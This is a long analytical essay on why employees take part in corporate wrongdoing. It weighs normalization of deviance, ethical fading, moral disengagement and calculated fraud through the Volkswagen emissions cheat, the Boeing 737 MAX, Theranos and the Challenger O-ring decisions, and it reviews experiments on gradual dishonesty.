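# Why engineers go along with corporate wrongdoing: normalization of deviance, ethical fading and what they predict for AI companies

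## Three scandals and the question of why staff went along

Corporate wrongdoing is illegal or harmful conduct that people carry out in the course of their jobs and, at least in part, for their employer's benefit. Executives can order it, but they can seldom do it alone. They need people to write the software, run the tests, fill in regulators' forms and answer their questions, and most of these people are salaried staff with professional training. Sociologists, psychologists and management scholars have tried for decades to explain why such staff take part, or see what is happening and keep quiet. They disagree about whether the staff knew at the time that they were doing wrong.

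How to prevent such scandals depends on why staff went along. If they knew the conduct was wrong and took part because they benefited, heavier penalties and a better chance of detection should deter them. If they had stopped seeing anything wrong, the threat of punishment would do little. The question also matters for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. If the leaders of such a company moved toward something illegitimate in small steps, much would depend on whether their engineers noticed and what they did next.

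### The three cases

From 2006, Volkswagen engineers designed diesel engines for the United States with a "defeat device," software that recognized the emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 cars with these engines, which on the road emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of harmful nitrogen oxides. In the Statement of Facts it agreed with the Department, Volkswagen admitted that engine developers wrote the software, their department heads approved it, quality managers helped hide it, and about 40 employees deleted files when the scheme was close to being discovered.

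Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and all 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the range of flight conditions in which MCAS could act. The pilots were responsible for giving information to the FAA group that set training rules for airline crews. Other Boeing staff, mostly engineers, had designed MCAS and later widened the conditions in which it could act.

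Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, sold blood tests that it claimed were fast, accurate and needed only a drop from a fingertip. Its own device, the Edison, often failed quality checks and ran only twelve kinds of test. The laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, while Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, led investors to believe that Theranos used only its own. A judge ordered the two to repay $452 million, most of it to twelve investors. One patient testified that Theranos had wrongly reported her as HIV-positive. According to the federal appeals court that upheld both convictions, laboratory associates ran the samples and laboratory directors dealt with the complaints (opinion in an appendix on file at the U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

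### Four ways of taking part

The people in these scandals did very different things, and calling them all "complicit" hides those differences. It helps to distinguish between designing a wrong, carrying it out, suspecting it, and staying silent about it. All four are ways of contributing, but whether any of them is a crime is a separate question.

Designers know the most about what a product does. Volkswagen's developers could hardly have written a program to detect emissions tests without knowing what it did, so ignorance of the software's function cannot explain their conduct.

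The people who carry out a scheme often outnumber those who devise it, and they may know much less. In November 2016 a third Boeing employee emailed the FAA an edited draft of the agency's training report. One of the two pilots had edited out a mention of MCAS. Boeing did not count the third employee among the deceivers in its admission. At Theranos, staff showed important visitors into a room with a device that seemed to be testing their blood. The device was running what employees called a "null protocol", and the laboratory secretly tested some of the visitors' samples on other companies' machines. Somebody who set up that room knew the demonstration was false, but somebody who only received a tube of blood in the laboratory may not have known.

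Employees who suspected something are harder to classify, because they could be right and still see only part of the wrongdoing. Erika Cheung joined the Theranos laboratory straight from college and ran its quality controls, in which a technician tests a sample of known concentration and checks that the machine's result falls within an acceptable range. She testified that about one control in four failed. The laboratory did not use failing devices on patients' samples, but she reasoned that such a high failure rate pointed to a fault in the whole system, and she came to regard the devices as "highly unreliable". Two laboratory directors, Adam Rosendorff and Mark Pandori, also formed doubts. Yet none of them could have learned from a quality-control log that Holmes had put drug companies' logos on reports praising the device, as she later admitted doing.

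Silence can be deceptive in one job and not in another. The Boeing pilots deceived the FAA largely by failing to correct a false impression. In 2015 one of them, with colleagues, had told the FAA that MCAS could act only in a rare high-speed turn, which was true at the time. Boeing then extended the software to almost the whole speed range. The pilots found out and did not tell the FAA group that relied on them for this information. A machinist who heard about the change could have kept quiet without deceiving anyone.

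People's involvement also changes over time, so the number of objectors and participants depends on the date one picks. In the autumn of 2006, lower-level Volkswagen engineers objected to the defeat device, and their supervisors backed them. That November, a head of engine development heard the matter, decided to continue the project and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In August 2015, nearly nine years later, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the test stand and on the road.

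### Four explanations, and what each implies about knowledge

Suppose a company tests a component against a written limit, the component slightly exceeds it, and an engineer signs the form anyway. What was in the engineer's mind?

One answer is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when a group keeps reinterpreting warning signs as acceptable until departures from its own standard seem normal. Vaughan drew the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, after earlier flights, and each time they and their managers reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Jerry Useem, in an *Atlantic* article excerpted by Longreads, writes that they sincerely believed nothing was wrong. On this account, the engineer with the form knows the reading is over the limit but signs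 as a matter of routine, because colleagues have treated small excesses as fine for years.

Ethical fading happens when people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision and see it as a purely technical or business matter. In the University of Notre Dame's *We’re not as ethical as we think we are*, management professor Ann Tenbrunsel says that people who don't realize a decision has ethical implications leave ethical criteria out of it and do what they want to do. This can happen to a person acting alone, with no long history of similar decisions. The engineer might sign the form because it was the last item before a deadline, without considering whether doing so was honest.

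Moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term, covers the ways people switch off self-condemnation, such as justification, euphemism and shifting responsibility. The engineer does notice the ethical question but explains it away. They may reason that the limit is overcautious anyway, that the manager has already decided, or that "deviation" is a strong word for two percent.

The rival to all of these explanations is amoral calculation, in which the engineer knows that signing is wrong but expects to benefit from it. This explanation requires only a motive and a low estimate of the chance of getting caught, with no special psychology.

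These accounts imply different things about who knew what, and when. If a group had normalized its conduct, its early documents should show people discussing the excess openly and in technical language, with outsiders as well as colleagues. Alarm should come late, after an accident or an awkward question from someone who does not share the group's habits. Ethical fading should leave much the same documents, so the two are hard to tell apart from documents alone. But a group that had revised its standard would defend the new one if challenged, whereas a group whose standard had faded might remember it after a plain question from a colleague. Moral disengagement should show up as excuses, since people who see nothing wrong do not need any. Calculation should show up as early secrecy, and perhaps as an estimate of what discovery would cost.

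The date of each piece of evidence therefore matters a great deal. In April 2014 Volkswagen staff gave a quality supervisor a presentation that included the fines per vehicle the company might face if American regulators found the defeat device. Staff were probably calculating the risks by then, but engineers had begun the design eight years earlier, and a group could drift for years and start calculating only once regulators asked questions. Late concealment is weak evidence of what people were thinking at the start. The order in November 2006 not to get caught is much stronger evidence, at least about the man who gave it. It doesn't show how his engineers understood it, which the fuller Volkswagen record helps to settle.

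Different explanations can also be true of different people in the same room, or of one person at different times. Little in the four accounts rules this out, though scholars who favour one account sometimes write as if it excluded the others.

### Why the records are hard to read

To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show that the accused meant to deceive. Almost everyone who contributes to a court record therefore has a stake in whether staff knew they were doing wrong, which is the point on which the explanations differ. A defendant who testifies that nobody saw anything wrong is also defending themselves, and a prosecutor who writes that the defendants knew is making the case the law requires.

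Volkswagen's Statement of Facts states flatly that named categories of supervisor knew the cars were illegal and the software cheated the test. Lawyers for the company and the government negotiated the text, and both sides acknowledged in it that they had left out further facts they knew. Unless otherwise indicated, "supervisors" in it means senior employees below the Management Board, so the board's absence from the story is no evidence that the board was ignorant. Volkswagen promised never to contradict the text in public, but individual employees made no such promise and may dispute it in their own cases. A grand jury indicted six people in January 2017, and the Department of Justice itself pointed out that the charges were accusations at that point. The company's admissions about those six people prove nothing against them.

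The Boeing record has a further weakness because no jury ever tried the company. *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (WTOP News, 2026) describes the sequence. The government charged Boeing in 2021 and deferred the prosecution. In 2024 it decided that Boeing had broken the terms and obtained an agreement to plead guilty, which the judge rejected. The government then asked to drop the charge, partly because a jury might acquit, and the judge consented in November 2025. An appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026 and again in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing has admitted the facts but has not been convicted. Lawyers for Mark Forkner, formerly the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, have said that he did not mislead regulators, the Deccan Herald reported, and a federal jury acquitted him of fraud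 in 2022.

Official accounts of Boeing also differ on how far up the company the trouble went. Prosecutors wrote in the 2021 agreement that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Four months earlier, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) had blamed "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management", along with the engineers' faulty assumptions and weak oversight by the FAA. Both accounts can be true, because the prosecutors were describing the deception of one FAA group over pilot training, while the committee was judging the whole aircraft programme. But each body also had its own purposes, since the prosecutors were justifying a settlement and staff of the committee's majority party wrote its report.

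Theranos comes closest to a proper test, because witnesses gave evidence under cross-examination in two trials of nearly four months each. One jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on the counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. Another convicted Balwani on all twelve of his counts. *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (Field, 2026) reported in October that the Supreme Court had declined to hear Balwani's appeal. But both verdicts concern the company's leaders. The laboratory staff appear in the record as witnesses, and a witness from a disgraced company has some reason to remember having had doubts early. Cheung's account is more reliable than most in this respect, because documents from the time confirmed that the Edison kept failing its checks.

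Memoirs aren't court testimony, but they have other problems as evidence. Denny Gioia coordinated recalls at the Ford Motor Company in the early 1970s, when the Ford Pinto was tending to catch fire after rear-end collisions, and he and his team twice decided not to recall it. About 17 years after leaving, he wrote that he remembered "no strong ethical overtones to the case whatsoever", although before and after his time at Ford he would have called a recall an ethical duty. His is the best-known first-person account of something like ethical fading, and it may well be accurate. But he was writing from memory, by then he taught the case to business students, and failing to notice an ethical problem reflects better on him than noticing it and doing nothing. Tenbrunsel herself has found that people tend to recall their past conduct as more ethical than it was.

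People predict their conduct no better than they recall it. Tenbrunsel cites a 2001 experiment by Woodzicka and LaFrance on sexually harassing questions in a job interview. Of the women who only imagined the interview, 68 percent predicted that they would refuse to answer. When the experimenters put women through a real one, none refused. A job interview is very different from work in an engine laboratory, but the result should make anyone less confident that they would have spoken up, which is what most outsiders start by assuming when they judge the staff in these cases.

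Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what staff understood at the time. On 15 November 2016, after a simulator session, one of the Boeing pilots told the other in a chat that MCAS was now active at low speed. His colleague's first response was that they would have to update a description in a manual. When the first pilot wrote "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", the colleague replied that it was not a lie, because no one had told them. The chat does not show whether either man saw any danger to passengers, though after 346 deaths it is easy to read it as a warning they ignored. Prosecutors treat it as the moment when both men knew that the FAA had been working from false information, and the words seem clear enough on that narrow point.

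Later analysis can mislead in the same way. Kingshuk Das became a laboratory director at Theranos in March 2016, reviewed the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, and told Holmes that the Edisons had apparently not been performing "from the very beginning". He had the whole series of results and the job of explaining it to a regulator, while an associate working a shift in 2014 saw only that day's failures.

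The best evidence of why staff went along is what people wrote before they expected an investigation, and there is less of it than there should be. Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents in 2015 after remarks by a company lawyer that several took as a hint to do so. The company has recovered many of them, but not necessarily all. The records are also biased toward firms whose conduct ended in a crash or a scandal, because those are the firms investigators examine. A firm whose engineers signed the same kind of form for twenty years without an accident or scandal leaves no court record, so it is hard to know how often the same habits lead to no harm.

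## How small departures come to seem normal

When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, Diane Vaughan was collecting cases of organizational misconduct and thought she had found another. The Presidential Commission on the accident (1986) found that rubber seals had failed in a joint of one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching in unusually cold weather, and managers had gone ahead anyway. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she checked three decisions that seemed to break NASA's rules against the rules themselves and found that all three complied. She dropped her hypothesis, spent most of a decade in the archives, and concluded that the accident came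 from "mistake, not misconduct".

### How damage became a baseline

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings, thin loops of rubber running around the booster, sealed each joint. The second ring was there in case the first leaked, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. The designers did not expect gas to touch the rings, so any burning of the rings was a departure from the design.

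Vaughan found the same five-step sequence of decisions repeated in the records of earlier flights. After a flight, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and found damage, which they treated as a sign of danger. They then analysed it and ran tests to see how bad it could become. If the results were reassuring, they and their managers reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. The next shuttle flew and came back safely. The amount of damage they had accepted then became the baseline for judging whatever they found next, so nobody had to propose lowering the standard.

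The erosion figures that the Presidential Commission assembled show the cycle at work. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody raised this at the reviews before the third flight, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. In February 1984 a flight came back with erosion in two joints, and now the engineers needed a reason to keep flying. Thiokol supplied two numbers. It calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and in its laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at a pressure far above that of a firing motor. The margin was

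(0.095 − 0.090) / 0.090 ≈ 0.056,

or a little under 6 percent. Marshall recorded that the erosion was no bar to future launches, and in March 1984 the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, later gave the Commission a much larger margin. He said a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a joint between segments had been 0.053 inches. He called this a factor of two and a half, though it is nearer 2.4. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095, and Mulloy agreed. Mulloy had compared what a ring could survive with the worst damage seen so far, a ratio that looks generous until worse damage occurs. Keel compared it with the worst damage the engineers thought possible.

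In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman denied that figures of this kind showed any safety margin. Officials had claimed "a safety factor of three" for a flight in January 1985 because the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. A bridge built to bear three times its expected load has a safety factor of three, but if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He also pointed out that the engineers had based NASA's formula for predicting erosion on a curve fitted to test data, and some of the data points lay at twice the height of the curve. If the 0.090 figure was anywhere near that uncertain, a margin of 6 percent meant very little.

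In April 1985 the erosion of a ring did exceed the limit. The ring, in a nozzle joint at the rear of the booster, had never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, 1.9 times the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, although gas eroded it by 0.032 inches too. Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a status NASA reserved for serious unresolved problems, and then waived it for each later flight, six in a row by the time of *Challenger*.

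His reasoning had some basis. The 0.090 limit assumed that the ring had sealed, and the engineers believed they knew why this one had not. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check for leaks. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure to 200. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, asked why an analysis that had failed for the nozzle joint should still be trusted for the joints between segments, one of which leaked on *Challenger*.

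The stronger leak check also made the damage more common. The air blew holes in the putty, and gas then shot through the holes onto the rings. At 50 pounds per square inch, 12 percent of flights had shown trouble with the nozzle rings. That rose to 56 percent after the first pressure increase and 88 percent after the second. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that he and his colleagues had realized the stronger check was causing more damage. By late 1985, an engineer who found a scorched ring could attribute it to a familiar cause and had probably seen several like it that year.

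### Why the cycle kept turning

Vaughan explains the repetition by three conditions acting together, and argues that no single one would have been enough.

One is the culture of the working group. The people responsible for the boosters built up a shared belief about how much damage was safe, a process Vaughan calls the production of culture. She was surprised that the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had shared this belief and had prepared the charts and risk assessments that justified the earlier launches. NASA's ordinary vocabulary made it easier for such a belief to form. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster papers, but Vaughan found them in the papers for other parts of the shuttle too. She traced them to a 1981 procedure that required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained after every precaution were acceptable. "Catastrophe"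 was also an official category of failure, and more than 700 parts shared the boosters' ranking. She says people expressed real worry by talking about having "a bad day".

That last argument is hard to reconcile with what Roger Boisjoly wrote. Boisjoly was a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, and on 31 July 1985 he warned his vice-president of engineering of a catastrophe "of the highest order" and specified that he meant loss of life. He called this his "honest and very real fear". People don't usually write like that when they are filling in a category. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!". Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told others on the seal team. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced the concern more widely, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right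 people." So by the second half of 1985 some of the group no longer saw the damage as normal, although the launches went on.

Vaughan's second condition, the culture of production, came from outside the group. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, and the agency responded by speeding up launches. Engineers had been trained to expect tight budgets and to treat compromise between cost, schedule and safety as part of the job. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on O-rings. He didn't need to be ordered to put parachutes first, because if one failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment, whereas an eroded ring had no serious economic consequences.

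The third condition is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organization's divisions, rules and paperwork keep people from understanding the whole situation. For example, a shuttle launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest until then, and soot got past the primary rings in two of the joints between segments. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol, in its 18-page analysis for the next flight, stated that low temperature had made the leakage more likely. The top review nine days later covered the matter in a single chart that did not mention temperature.

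The way problems were classified also kept them from senior managers. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme above Marshall's level, told the Presidential Commission that the booster project had not counted O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had never gone into the log that his office reviewed. He did not know about the launch constraint either. The Commission was less forgiving than Vaughan and criticized Marshall's managers for tending to keep serious problems to themselves. Vaughan replies that the O-ring damage was common knowledge, but that people higher up did not learn how serious it was. Her reply is convincing about the erosion but less so about the launch constraint, which NASA's rules required Marshall to report upward.

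### The evening of 27 January

The forecast for the *Challenger* launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. At 8:45 the evening before, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed it in a telephone conference. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiff, and that sealing a joint with it is like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol had tested this by pulling metal away from a compressed ring. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature they had experience with.

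NASA's side objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also leaked soot. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

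The participants compared temperatures only among the flights that had shown O-ring damage, and those show no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage and found a pattern. Damage had occurred on three of the twenty flights with O-rings at 66 degrees or above, and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever made this comparison, so Boisjoly had to argue from photographs and the colour of the soot.

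Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Presidential Commission, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision among themselves. When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. No safety officer was on the call because, according to the Commission, "no one thought to invite" one.

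Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and no one could prove that the motor would fail. Boisjoly had felt this reversal at the time, but Lund said that he himself had not noticed it and should have.

### Mistake or managerial pressure

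In the first decade after the accident, most social scientists attributed it to groupthink rather than to drift or pressure, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for what happens when a close-knit group suppresses its own doubts. Vaughan's 1996 book displaced that account, but the main rival to her explanation has always been the official one. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

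Considerable evidence supports this. Lund testified that Mulloy and Hardy rejected his reasoning, and that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Thiokol also had reason to worry about its contract, since Boisjoly had written in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor work to a competitor if the company did not find a solution. But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

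Vaughan objects that the Commission heard a skewed set of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the conference, and the Commission called the seven who opposed the launch and none of those who favoured it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching that evening, but he conceded that some had since said they would have supported the decision. Both claims can be true if the supporters kept quiet, as people tend to do when managers already favour the decision they want.

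Some of Vaughan's other corrections are weaker than she suggests. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote in 1977 that "no change" to the joint design was unacceptable, and Vaughan accuses the Presidential Commission of misquoting him as calling the design itself unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quoted the "no change" wording correctly. It also reported that Ray drafted a 1979 memo, signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the joint "completely unacceptable". However, Ray later joined the team that changed the joint, and Vaughan says that he and Boisjoly both regarded the boosters as an acceptable risk until the night before the launch.

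The two sides are closer on the earlier years than Vaughan allows. The Presidential Commission itself found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'", which describes most of her cycle. Pressure from a customer cannot explain why Thiokol's own engineers wrote the justification for flying with erosion in 1984. The group also recorded the problem openly, putting the erosion depths and limits on charts and briefing NASA headquarters in August 1985 on every case of damage until then. This is much what one would expect of people who had revised their standard and believed in it.

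A smaller episode fits neither account well. In December 1985 Russell asked to have the O-ring problem removed from the list of open issues, although his team had not solved it. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old items closed. Russell's action looks more like going along with a request about paperwork than like acting on a sincere belief or taking a calculated risk.

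The harder objection to Vaughan came from Boisjoly. She sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and by her account he was the only one who disputed it. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, because if the group's culture produced the decision, it is not obvious why two men who had spent years in that culture fought the decision so hard. Vaughan explains very well how a baseline moves over four years, but says less about why some people accepted it on a particular evening and others did not. The Commission explains more of that difference by pointing to rank and NASA's displeasure.

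NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return, killing all seven aboard. The tank's requirements ruled out such debris, but foam had come loose on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and engineers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explicitly used Vaughan's account and compared the foam with the O-rings. This is the strongest support her theory has had, since the accident involved different hardware and mostly different people, but it is not independent, because Vaughan testified to the Board and then helped write its report. The reissue of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) has a new preface on what the second accident meant for her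 and for the argument.

The theory has to be extended to cover corporate crime, because Vaughan's engineers were following their employer's rules and, in her view, deceived nobody. An engineer who helps to cheat a regulator breaks a standard that someone else set and still enforces, so colleagues cannot change it by agreeing among themselves. It is an open question whether this kind of drift can end in deliberate fraud, and the Volkswagen case tests it.

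### One person and a series of small steps

Vaughan describes a group with reviews and written precedents. A person with neither can also slide into wrongdoing through incremental commitment, in which small acts lead to a serious one and each makes the next harder to refuse. This is partly because, to be consistent, anyone who refuses the tenth step has to explain how it differs from the ninth. The famous illustration is Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the electric shocks rose by 15 volts at a time. Four more recent sets of experiments tested whether the gradual increase itself makes people more likely to go along.

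In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman studied people who watch somebody else misbehave. Participants acted as checkers, approving or rejecting other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of coins. The estimates rose gradually over many rounds for some checkers and all at once for others. Checkers were more willing to approve inflated estimates that had risen gradually. From four studies, Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was partly because the checkers had not noticed the change. If the result is right, it applies more to supervisors and auditors than to the person who cheats.

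In *The slippery slope* (2015), David Welsh and three colleagues tested whether people cheat more when temptation grows gradually. In one of their studies, participants scored their own answers to a set of problems and could claim money for answers they had not found. One group was offered a reward per problem that rose over three rounds, from 25 cents to a dollar to $2.50. The other had no such temptation until the last round, when it was offered $2.50 per problem. About twice as many people cheated in the last round in the gradual group as in the other. Welsh and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement, meaning that the gradual group had practised making excuses. They also found that the effect was weaker among people they had prompted to think about avoiding mistakes.

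In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and two colleagues had 80 volunteers advise a partner on how much money a jar contained. When volunteers earned more if the partner guessed too high, their exaggerations grew over many rounds. The exaggerations did not grow when lying helped only the partner. Some volunteers did the task in a brain scanner, and their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as they kept lying. The size of the drop predicted how much bigger the next lie would be. Garrett and colleagues concluded that a discomfort that normally holds people back had faded. The scans are consistent with that, though amygdala activity is a rough guide to what people feel.

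*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and three colleagues, reported a result in the opposite direction. Players competed in an auction in which they could gain an unfair advantage by bribing an official. Some could offer a severe bribe straight away, while others got the chance only after a smaller form of corruption. Across four studies, players were more likely to commit severe bribery when the opportunity came abruptly. Köbis and colleagues held the payoffs constant, and differences in how players judged the acts did not explain the gap. They suggested that people might find a single serious act easier to live with than a string of small ones, each of which needs its own justification.

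The bribery game's results may conflict with those of Welsh and colleagues partly because the designs differed. In the Welsh study the wrong was the same in every round, a false claim about one's own score, and only the reward grew. In the bribery game the wrong became more serious, so a player could tell the small act from the large one and stop before it. The O-rings are more like the first case, since each flight involved the same decision about a slightly worse ring. All of these experiments also lasted only an hour or so and involved strangers and small sums. None of them let participants rely on a colleague's approval from the year before, which was the main influence at NASA.

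### Doubts about the dishonesty research

Research on dishonesty has had a serious problem with fabricated data, and two of these four papers have a co-author connected to it. The problem centres on a 2012 paper by Gino, Bazerman, Dan Ariely and two others, which reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. In 2021 three behavioural scientists who write the blog *Data Colada* showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments, a comparison of mileage reports by an insurance company's customers. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data, has said that they came from the insurer and that he did not fabricate them.

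In 2023 the same bloggers published evidence of tampering in four of Gino's papers. One was the 2012 paper, where the evidence concerned a different experiment. The other three were on authenticity, on cheating and creativity, and on how people feel about professional networking. Harvard investigated, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies misconduct and has sued. The journals have retracted all four papers.

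Neither the 2009 coin-jar study nor the 2016 brain study, which Ariely co-authored, was among the four. There is little reason to doubt the brain study on Ariely's account, because its volunteers took part in Sharot's laboratory in London and the doubts about him concern data from an insurance company. The coin-jar study is more open to doubt, because Gino was its first author and the findings against her concern experiments that she worked on herself. Nobody has shown anything wrong with it, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily unless other researchers replicate it.

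Neither Gino nor Ariely co-wrote the other two papers. Welsh and colleagues drew on a 2011 paper by Gino and Joshua Margolis, which is not one of the four, for their idea about prompting people to avoid mistakes, but their main result does not depend on it. The two remaining studies compared gradual with abrupt temptation most directly, and their results conflict.

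## Volkswagen: did drift or decision produce the fraud?

If Volkswagen's engineers drifted into fraud, they must have got used to breaking a nitrogen oxide limit that they knew the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set and still enforced.

The fullest record is the Statement of Facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. The statement identifies supervisors only by letters.

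### From a noise setting to a cheat

To sell a car in the United States, carmakers must disclose to the EPA, and justify, every part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or engine speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. A car may weaken its controls while the engine starts, or to protect itself from damage. A design that weakens them in normal driving without such a reason is a defeat device. The line isn't perfectly sharp, and engineers could conceivably stretch "protecting the engine" a little further with each model until they had crossed it.

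Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let it drive in place, and they publish the exact pattern of speeds in advance. Volkswagen's software looked for that pattern and switched the car between two settings, "dyno mode" for tests and "street mode" for everything else.

The idea came from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, which called it the "acoustic function". According to a civil complaint that New York's attorney general filed in 2016, Audi's engineers had developed it years earlier for European cars. They wanted to inject extra fuel to quieten a noisy diesel, but this raised emissions, so the software left out the extra fuel during tests. On 17 May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer emailed colleagues about using the function in the new American diesel, the EA 189. The engineer called it "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its only purpose was to recognize and defeat the test, and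 warned that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project.

Stricter American limits would apply in full from 2007. By then the supervisors in engine development had realized that they could not build a diesel that met the limits and that enough Americans would want to buy. Selling diesels in the United States was one of the company's strategic goals. During 2006 one supervisor authorized engineers to use the software, although some employees doubted that it was proper. That November the head of engine development overruled the objectors with his order not to get caught.

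The argument continued in 2007, when technical problems divided the emissions team. On 5 October, a new head of engine development chaired a meeting that Volkswagen admits was contentious. He let the project go ahead, knowing that the cars would pass the tests only with the software. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with the governor of California, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

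Audi's engineers, meanwhile, were designing a larger 3.0-litre engine with a subtler cheat. The engine cleaned its exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, and the software injected less of it on the road than in a test. A full dose would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, and more frequent servicing. Drift is easier to believe here, because the dose is an ordinary engineering setting that someone could reduce a little at a time. Audi took until July 2016, eight months after it first admitted to undeclared software in this engine, to concede the last elements that counted as a defeat device. The delay may have come from a real disagreement about what the rules allowed, or it may have been bargaining. Volkswagen admitted that the software was designed to detect and evade the tests, which leaves little room for an innocent explanation.

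### Making the cheat more reliable

In 2012 some of the cars on American roads began to break down, and engineers suspected that the cheating software was the cause. The cars seemed to be staying in the cleaner dyno mode on the road, which probably put more strain on the exhaust system than it could take. That July engineers explained this to the head of engine development and, separately, to a quality supervisor, using a document that showed how the software worked. Both told the engineers to destroy the document.

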